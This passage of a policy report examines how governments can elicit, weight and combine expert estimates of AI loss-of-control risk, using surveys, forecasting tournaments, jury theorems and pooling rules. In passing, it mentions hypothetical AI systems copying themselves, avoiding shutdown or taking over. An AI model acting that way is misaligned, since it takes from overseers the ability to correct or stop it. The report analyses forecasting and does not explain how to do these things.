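| C | 30% (15–50) | 30% (15–50) |
| D | 60% (40–80) | 40% (20–60) |
| E | 80% (60–95) | 45% (25–70) |
| Average | 40% (26–56) | 32% (16–52) |

During the discussion, the experts learn that D and E were counting attacks by criminals who use AI agents, while the others were counting only attacks that agents carried out without being told to. The organisers choose the narrower meaning, and D and E lower their estimates. B learns of a recent incident and raises theirs. C hears nothing new and keeps the same estimate.

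Much of the original disagreement was therefore about what the question meant. The remaining range, from 15% to 45%, is closer to a real difference of opinion. The government should publish all five final estimates, because none of them matches the average of 32%.

Victoria Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the IDEA protocol with 76 people in eight groups, who estimated 14 future quantities and events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individual members' estimates, and the second round improved the estimates further. The researchers did not run ordinary meetings for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the protocol and how much from averaging.

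### Weighting experts by test questions

IDEA usually gives every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field, using questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Reputation is a poor substitute for such a test. Mark Burgman and colleagues (2011) found that experts agreed about which of their peers would do best on a set of questions, but these rankings predicted actual performance poorly.

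For each question, experts usually give a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. Cooke's method measures calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 questions, about one correct answer should fall below the expert's range, nine between the bottom of the range and the middle estimate, nine between the middle estimate and the top, and one above the range. An expert with exactly that pattern gets the top score of 1.

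Suppose an overconfident expert has five answers in each of the four places, so that half the answers fall outside a range that should miss only a tenth of them. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do this badly by chance, here about 0.0001. The method multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can avoid misses by giving enormous ones. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

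Critics asked whether Cooke's weights would still help on questions that had not been used to set them. Robert Clemen tested this in 2008 by leaving out one question at a time. The weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke replied that the test was biased against his method, and later tests on more data favoured his method.

In 2021 Cooke, Deniz Marti and Thomas Mazzuchi analysed the answers of 530 experts to 580 test questions. On their measure, Cooke's weights improved accuracy by 65% compared with averaging the experts' middle estimates, while combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights improved it by 46%. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were, which needs no test questions. Cooke has an interest in the dispute, but the data are public.

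### From manuscripts to risk assessments

A planted error has a known location and a correct answer. Some faults in AI risk assessments do too, such as the slip from "very low likelihood" to "highly unlikely" in Annex A of the British paper. But reviewers have no correct answer to check against when they ask whether a draft gives too much space to loss of control, or whether "hypothetical" makes a risk sound too small. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how many factual mistakes a review will miss than to whether it will improve the overall judgement.

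Test questions have a similar limit. AI experts could be asked to predict next year's incidents or test results, and some forecasting tournaments have scored them on such predictions. But someone who predicts next year's incidents well may have a poor understanding of what much more capable systems would do. A government that used these scores to weight estimates of catastrophe would be assuming that experts who make better short-term predictions also estimate catastrophe better, which nobody has been able to check.

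### Changes that would cost little

A government could get much of the benefit without running a full elicitation if it gave each reviewer a specific job as well as the whole draft. One reviewer might compare every important claim with its source, while another looks only for missing scenarios and evidence. Looking for omissions matters because every AI system in Litvak's study failed to find them, and the Kansas assessment left out the daily washing of animal pens.

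Officials could also run the draft through models from several companies on a secure system before people review it. A person would have to check the models' comments, since perhaps one in six would be wrong. Using several companies' models would make it less likely that, for example, an OpenAI model was the only one reviewing a chapter about OpenAI. AI can also catch vague comments before reviewers submit them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), by Kim, Deng and colleagues, describes an experiment at the ICLR conference in which reviewers received automated suggestions on more than 20,000 reviews. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, and the new versions were more informative.

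If the reviewers meet, each should write down a probability and a range before and after the meeting, which takes a few minutes per question. For the most disputed chapter, the government could split its reviewers into two groups that don't talk to each other until both have reported. Ministers could then see whether the two groups reached the same conclusion. With eight reviewers, as in 2023, this would mean two groups of four at almost no extra cost.

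## Surveys and forecasts of AI risk by experts

The British government published no estimates of the likelihood of a loss of control from its eight reviewers, and it may not have asked for any. Other organisations have asked thousands of people for such estimates. The typical answer ranges from about one in a thousand to one in five, depending on whom they asked and how they worded the question. Nobody can check the long-run estimates yet, but some shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. Of these, most of the experts' forecasts about AI were too cautious.

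### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In October 2023, the month the British paper appeared, the Berkeley research group AI Impacts ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. The group wrote to people who had published in the previous year at six leading conferences and journals (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). It offered them $50 to take part and kept the invitation vague to avoid mainly attracting people with strong views on AI risk. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

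The researchers put three versions of a question about extinction to different groups, which they chose at random.

| What AI might do | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause human extinction, or disempower humanity about as severely and permanently | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Cause the same outcome because people are unable to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

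The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. The answers about control are also inconsistent with the others. Extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, since it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, yet the people asked about it gave twice the median probability. This is unlikely to be chance, because the 2022 edition of the survey produced the same two medians. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. If a minister is told that "AI researchers put the risk at 10%", that figure therefore partly reflects how the question was worded.

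Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The form of the question mattered too. Respondents who were asked to name the year in which the chance would reach 50% put the all-tasks milestone 17 years away, while those who were asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues count these effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

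Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the all-tasks date moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Over the next year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The answers on extinction barely changed over that year, so researchers expected powerful AI much sooner but did not, on the whole, think it more dangerous than before.

The respondents' most common worry was the spread of false information, not extinction. Asked how much concern various problems deserved over the next thirty years, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for false information, and 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. In the Council on Foreign Relations' more recent *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, AI governance experts named job disruption, democratic backsliding and AI companies' power over their regulators among their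 top concerns. Neither result shows how likely experts think these harms are.

### Who answers and who doesn't

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues had a response rate of 15%, which is normal for such a big survey but means that the results could differ a lot from the views of everyone invited. Among respondents, 38% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, for example through human extinction. If none of the non-respondents shared that view, only about 6% of the people invited would hold it, and if all of them did, about 91% would. Neither extreme is realistic. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that willingness to answer had skewed the results and found no large effect, but they could not observe the opinions of people who did not reply.

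Self-selection can be far stronger than this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports survey answers from people who attended an event at Harvard University. Before it began, their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who attend an event on the subject tend to be worried about it already.

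*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many machine learning experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety research, and those who knew least were also the least concerned. The paper suggests that this lack of knowledge affects how people assess the risk. The cause could also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. A government that invites safety researchers will therefore get higher estimates than one that invites machine learning researchers in general, and it can't assume that either group is neutral.

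### The 2022 persuasion tournament

Most surveys give people a few minutes and no reason to think hard. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, tried to fix both problems with its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions) estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and engineered or natural diseases. They forecast alone, argued in teams, revised their numbers and wrote out their reasons.

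The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts made in 2022, so it rewarded participants for writing persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say. The second reward is based on the hope that people who understand others' views also have better views themselves, which is plausible but unproven for risks like these.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups differed most on AI, with the median AI expert giving a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates for every risk.

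Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after months of argument neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on long-term questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support of this, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

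Another explanation is that much of the debate took place in written comments between people who mostly didn't know each other's names. One participant, replying to the institute's announcement, recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the subject in the meantime. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to such complex questions. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

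The experts were also unusual in that about 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This may have raised the experts' estimates of AI risk, though it can't have raised them far above those of ordinary AI researchers, whose median in the 2023 survey was 5% for a broader outcome. The superforecasters' estimate was low partly because they doubted that very advanced AI would arrive. When the institute asked them to assume that it would arrive by 2070, their estimate of the extinction risk more than quadrupled.

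### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a sceptical group of nine superforecasters and two experts, and a concerned group of 11 experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and members of the effective altruism movement had suggested the concerned participants. For eight weeks the two groups read, wrote and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

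A group concerned about AI risk and a group of sceptics estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics were only partly responsible for the small fall in the concerned group's median. Three of the six concerned forecasters who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

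The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The researchers then looked for cruxes, which they defined as questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's forecasts the most. In their example of a strong crux, a concerned forecaster starts at 25% and thinks a certain reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. The forecast will drop to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average to the original forecast (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). A government could ask its own reviewers for these numbers to learn what evidence would change each person's forecast.

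One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR, the testing organisation formerly called ARC Evals, or a similar body would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The participants did not expect to resolve much of their disagreement by the end of the decade.

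Their views of the more distant future explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned a 40% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, including large falls in population or well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

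The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans often wiped out less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents. An expert on computer networks or biological weapons has no special authority to judge which starting point is better. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the journal version, presents the study as a test of the limits of this kind of debate.

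Still, the two groups may have disagreed less about policy than about probability. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of most people dying as to a 25% chance. The sceptics also said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds. The Hugging Face breach of 2026 is at least close to such a demonstration, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

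### The expert panel's forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a continuing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It surveys the same people each time, so a change in the answers is more likely to mean that they have changed their minds. Its *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists. The rest were economists, people from industry and staff of policy think tanks, so the experts are a different population from the one AI Impacts surveyed.

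In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the risk at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030. The estimates rose to 5% and 10% if AI can by then match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. Forecasters on both sides thought that fast progress would leave society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before deaths reached 10%.

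Splitting the question this way is an improvement because it separates people's views on how fast AI will progress from their views on its dangers. It also leaves no single headline number, so a minister would have to decide how likely rapid progress is before using either estimate.

The numbers from different studies are hard to compare for another reason, which is that they refer to different disasters.

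| Study and respondents | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey, AI researchers | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2023 paired study, concerned group | Extinction or near-permanent collapse | 2100 | 20% |
| 2023 paired study, sceptics | Extinction or near-permanent collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |
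| 2026 panel, experts, slow progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| 2026 panel, experts, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 10% |

A takeover that left everyone alive but powerless would count only in the first row of the table. It would also fit the definition of loss of control better than most of the outcomes listed there.

The panel also estimated the chance of a smaller disaster by the end of 2050, defined as a single AI-caused event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, higher than the median expert (62%) and the median member of the public (35%). Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event occurs, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. This forecast is more useful to a government than most because the event is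 serious enough to prepare for, and it may come soon enough for the forecast to be checked.

The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, but these did not count under the institute's rules because Anthropic had already released the models.

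### Forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probability each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
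| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the results don't support concluding that the experts were right to be more worried. Both groups were too optimistic about cheap hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The typical forecaster did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not occur.

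Later forecasts show the same pattern of underestimating AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the panel's median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a difficult programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, though on a set of problems that will change. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

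The AI Impacts survey had the largest error. In 2023, its respondents expected AI to take about 22 years to prove theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians and AI had proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, by November 2026.

Some forecasters have been too cautious about AI progress, but others have expected too much too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent public predictions, had settled five by September 2026. It judged four of them wrong, all because progress was slower than predicted. These included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only correct prediction was the olympiad gold medal.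 The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most, so its results don't fairly measure the accuracy of experts in general.

Volunteers surveyed about AI progress in 2025 did better. Their combined forecast was about right on test scores, too low on companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that the survey was partly meant to track whether events were following the AI Futures Project's own scenario, in which AI speeds up AI research. People who follow that debate closely were probably more likely to take part. The volunteers also had to forecast only one year ahead.

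Experts therefore seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, while some famous predictions overestimated how quickly it would change jobs and society. An assessment of loss of control needs both kinds of forecast, because the risk depends on what AI systems will be able to do and how much power people will have given them.

### How the forecasts moved in November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the small group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts for advanced AI sharply earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* says all its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task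 before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

The group had been moving its forecasts earlier all year, but more slowly. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one author's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update by the AI Futures Project moved its dates only slightly earlier. Sentinel, another forecasting group, also revised its date for superhuman AI in the autumn, from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026).

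These are the views of two small groups that specialize in the subject, not survey results. The institute's panel gave a very different answer in April and May 2026. Its median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected this in about 2050 if it happened at all. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform most professionals at most non-physical work. The AI Futures Project expects a harder milestone, AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, more than twenty years earlier.

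Part of the gap may be due to timing, since the panel answered before a summer and autumn of rapid progress. Its expectations had already been rising. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average estimate of AI's importance by 2040 rose in both groups. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be "the technology of the century", on a par with electricity, rose from 38% to 53%.

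The panel's experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow, so their answers link an earlier date to a higher risk, though the two are not the same. If the AI Futures Project is even roughly right about the next two years, the relevant figure from that survey is the 10% for rapid progress.

### Using the numbers to review a draft

Surveys are most useful to a reviewer for checking claims about what experts think. The British paper stated that "many experts" thought a loss of control very unlikely and that many were concerned about it. In the AI Impacts survey from the same month, about 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI less than a 5% chance, and 38% gave them at least 10%. These results make both statements defensible, though the survey covered a wider range of outcomes than loss of control. They came out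 too late for the government to use, but the 2022 edition was available. Citing its figures would have been much more informative for ministers than writing "many".

A reviewer can also check whether a draft relies on old opinions. An assessment that cites a 2023 survey for the date of human-level AI relies on people whose forecasts for mathematics were wrong by more than twenty years. The survey's estimates of extinction risk are just as old, but nobody knows whether they were wrong or in which direction.

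The institute found almost no correlation in the tournament's data between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-run risk, so short-run accuracy gives little reason to favor either the higher or the lower estimates. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will look better at forecasting AI, but they could still be wrong about whether it leads to extinction.

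Even waiting until 2100 would not settle which group's forecast was better. In the paired study, the concerned group gave an 80% chance that there would be no catastrophe by then, and the sceptics gave a 99.88% chance. That outcome is only about 1.25 times as likely on the sceptics' view as on the concerned group's, so it would be weak evidence for the sceptics. Researchers also can't measure calibration from a single event, and nobody could score the forecasts if AI caused human extinction.

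Forecasters can be well calibrated where there are many cases. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes a study of about one million settled questions on four forecasting platforms, covering periods from hours to years. The study found that predictions generally matched how often events occurred in 12 subject areas, though they were consistently biased in some very consequential areas.

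AI can now do much of this short-term forecasting too. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own test (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with a company that makes such agents, but a year earlier he had argued that they could not compete with the best human forecasters. A government could use them to get quick, cheap forecasts of next year's incidents or test scores and compare these with its experts' answers. On the risk of extinction, AI forecasters have no more of a track record than human ones, and they have probably learned from the same surveys.

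## How much agreement among experts proves about an uncertain risk

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, so a minister may ask instead whether the experts agree. Agreement is often good evidence. If nine engineers who have seen other bridges fail inspect a bridge separately and all call it unsafe, the government should close it. Agreement about loss of control is weaker evidence, because the experts have nothing comparable to inspect and many of them have read the same papers.

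### Nine judges and a majority vote

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet studied groups that settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote. He assumed that each member is right more than half the time and that the members' mistakes are unrelated. Under these assumptions, larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, and very large groups are almost never wrong. For example, if nine judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

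Unanimity would be far stronger evidence. All nine judges would be right together about 4% of the time and wrong together about once in 50,000 cases, so a unanimous verdict would be about 2,000 times as likely to be right as wrong. Unanimity would also be rare, so if a panel is unanimous on one hard question after another, its members are probably not judging independently, or they have settled on wording too vague for anyone to reject.

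Condorcet's result implies that majority voting makes a group less accurate than its individual members when they are usually wrong. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right about 27% of the time, and a larger group does even worse. Nobody knows whether AI experts are right more than half the time about loss of control. On the most similar questions with known answers, about how fast AI would improve, most of them erred in the same direction.

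The question must also have a right answer, as "Will an AI system escape human control for more than a year before 2040?" does. The answer to "Does this risk deserve serious attention?" depends partly on what people value, so a large majority for "yes" may show only that the experts share priorities.

### When experts share their mistakes

Experts who work separately can still make the same mistake. In *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann explain that a secret ballot stops people from influencing each other's votes but does not make the votes independent. Shared evidence, methods or vocabulary can push everyone toward the same answer.

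Suppose the nine judges all rely on one laboratory report, which is misleading one time in six. Each judge is right 80% of the time when the report is sound and 20% of the time when it is misleading, which is still 70% overall. But the majority is now right about 82% of the time instead of 90%. Even a million judges could not get past 83%, because they would all share the same report, and it is sound in only five cases out of six.

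A similar calculation applies when experts give estimates instead of votes. Suppose that every expert's error has the same typical size and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging n estimates is then as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 40 experts, the size of the UN panel, and a correlation (r) of 0.3, the formula gives 40 / 12.7, or about three. A thousand such experts would also give about three, because the result can never exceed 1/r. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how quickly the value of an extra source can fall when sources depend on each other. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) calls their result surprising.

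The formula implies that adding one expert whose errors are unrelated to those of the first 40 would improve the estimate more than adding a thousand experts similar to the first 40. However, the minister would have to give the new expert about a quarter of the total weight, and few committees would agree to that.

Nobody can measure the correlation for AI risk while the true answer is unknown, so the figure of 0.3 is only an illustration. At 0.1, the 40 experts would count as about eight independent ones, and at 0.5 as about two. At all three values, a statement would have far more signatures than independent judgements behind it.

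Discussion makes it harder to judge how much agreement proves. When panel members share what they know, each becomes better informed, but their opinions also come to depend on the same sources. Agreement after a long meeting may therefore be better founded than agreement before it, but less independent. This is another reason to record each member's estimate before and after the discussion.

### When everyone relies on the same argument

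Experts can also agree because they all accept one argument, which may contain a mistake that none of them has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The number holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

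P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The chance of a catastrophe is the sum of two parts. The first is the report's own estimate multiplied by the chance that its argument is sound. The second is the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of a catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The second part is then one in a million, and the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Almost all of that total comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

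One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that the report's argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite research on medical journals which estimated that between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Longer arguments also have more steps that could be wrong. One analysis behind the Brookhaven collider's safety case took about 30 steps. Even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the analysis, far more than the risk it had calculated.

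A mistake can be in the theory, the model built from it, or the arithmetic. American physicists who tested a hydrogen bomb in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They understood the theory and knew the stakes were high. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

A mistake in a moderate risk estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more. Ord and colleagues accept that they could be wrong themselves, but calculate that even a reader who thought them 90% likely to be mistaken should raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

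The correction matters much less for AI, because few experts give such tiny numbers. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 is 0.38%. If, for illustration, their reasoning has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, and the risk would then be 5%, the corrected estimate is about 0.84%, roughly double. The same correction would lower an estimate of 20% to 18.5%, and one of 99% to about 90%. Doubt about an argument is therefore a reason for less confidence in both very low and very high estimates. Some forecasters will already have allowed for their own mistakes, and correcting their numbers again would count the same doubt twice.

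Asking more people to approve the same argument does little to reduce the chance of a hidden flaw. A second argument that starts from different facts helps much more. If two arguments each have one chance in a thousand of failing, for unrelated reasons, both will fail about once in a million cases. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes asks how scientists know they are not wrong about global warming. Much of her answer is that different kinds of evidence, from basic physics to temperature records, lead to the same conclusion. Experts who worry about loss of control and those who are sceptical of it both still rely heavily on analogies and on experiments with today's models.

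### Combining 0.1% and 20%

Officials often want a single number even when experts disagree. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried expert puts it at 20%, which is close to the gap between the two groups in the 2023 paired study. The ordinary average is about 10%. The other common method converts the two estimates to odds (1 to 999 and 1 to 4), multiplies them and takes the square root. This gives odds of about 1 to 63, or 1.6%, which is about a sixth of the ordinary average.

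Averaging the experts' probabilities makes sense if one of them is roughly right and the minister has no idea which, as the online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues. The odds method, which takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds, treats an extreme estimate as a sign of strong evidence. If the sceptic's estimate fell from 0.1% to 0.001%, the average would stay at about 10%, but the geometric mean would fall to about 0.16%. That drop would be right if the sceptic had learned something important, but badly wrong if the sceptic was merely overconfident.

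In *Opinion Pooling*, the philosophers Elkin and Pettigrew compare rules for combining opinions by listing properties that a good rule might have. One is that the result shouldn't depend on whether a group combines its opinions before or after learning a new fact. Averaging lacks this property unless one person gets all the weight. But Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that the property is always desirable. If two people at a racetrack learn that a horse won yesterday, and only one of them had expected it to win, that person's opinion arguably deserves more weight from then on.

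Geometric pooling can give different answers depending on how someone divides up the possibilities. Two forecasters may both give a 50% chance of a dry day but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Pooling dry, light rain and heavy rain as three outcomes then puts the combined chance of a dry day slightly above 50%. Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no pooling rule suits every occasion.

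Even when experts agree perfectly, the right combined estimate depends on how they reached their numbers. Suppose two experts each put the probability of a catastrophe at 25%. If they have read the same evidence, 25% is a sensible combined estimate. If they both started at 50% and each found separate evidence against it, the combined estimate should be 10%. If they both started at 10% and each found separate evidence for it, the combined estimate should be 50%. A government that asks only for the final numbers can't tell these cases apart.

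The choice of rule sometimes makes no difference to the decision. If a precaution is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 1%, both 1.6% and 10% justify it. But if it is worthwhile only above 5%, only the 10% figure justifies it, so whoever picks the rule has made the decision and should at least tell the minister so.

### Asking how much experts don't know

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, an issue brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes up chance and ignorance. He describes a six-sided die with three sides hidden. Of the visible sides, one has a star and two are blank, so one side in six is known to have a star and as many as four in six could have one. Lohn calls the first number belief, the strength of the evidence for something, and the second plausibility, what remains after removing the evidence against it. The gap between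 them is ignorance.

Two experts with very different probabilities might have found equally little evidence of danger. In Lohn's example, a sceptic and a worried expert both have a belief of 0.05% in a catastrophe. The sceptic also has considerable evidence that no catastrophe will happen, so the sceptic's probability is 0.1%. The worried expert has almost no evidence either way, so the worried expert's probability is 25%. They disagree about whether there are good reasons to feel safe, and a minister could ask them about that.

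Combining such answers is no easier than combining probabilities. Lohn imagines one expert who is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another who is 20% certain. If both leave the rest of their belief undecided, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%, because each has supplied separate evidence of danger and none against it. If both assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, one standard method gives 4.2%. Lohn admits that the methods can give strange results. His simplest and best recommendation is to also ask every expert how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

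### What procedure does to a consensus

Members of a panel usually have to agree on a text, which affects what it includes. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement had drawn attention to expected outcomes and away from extreme ones, which policymakers also needed to understand. One of their examples was the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range excluded rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which the panel did not know how to estimate.

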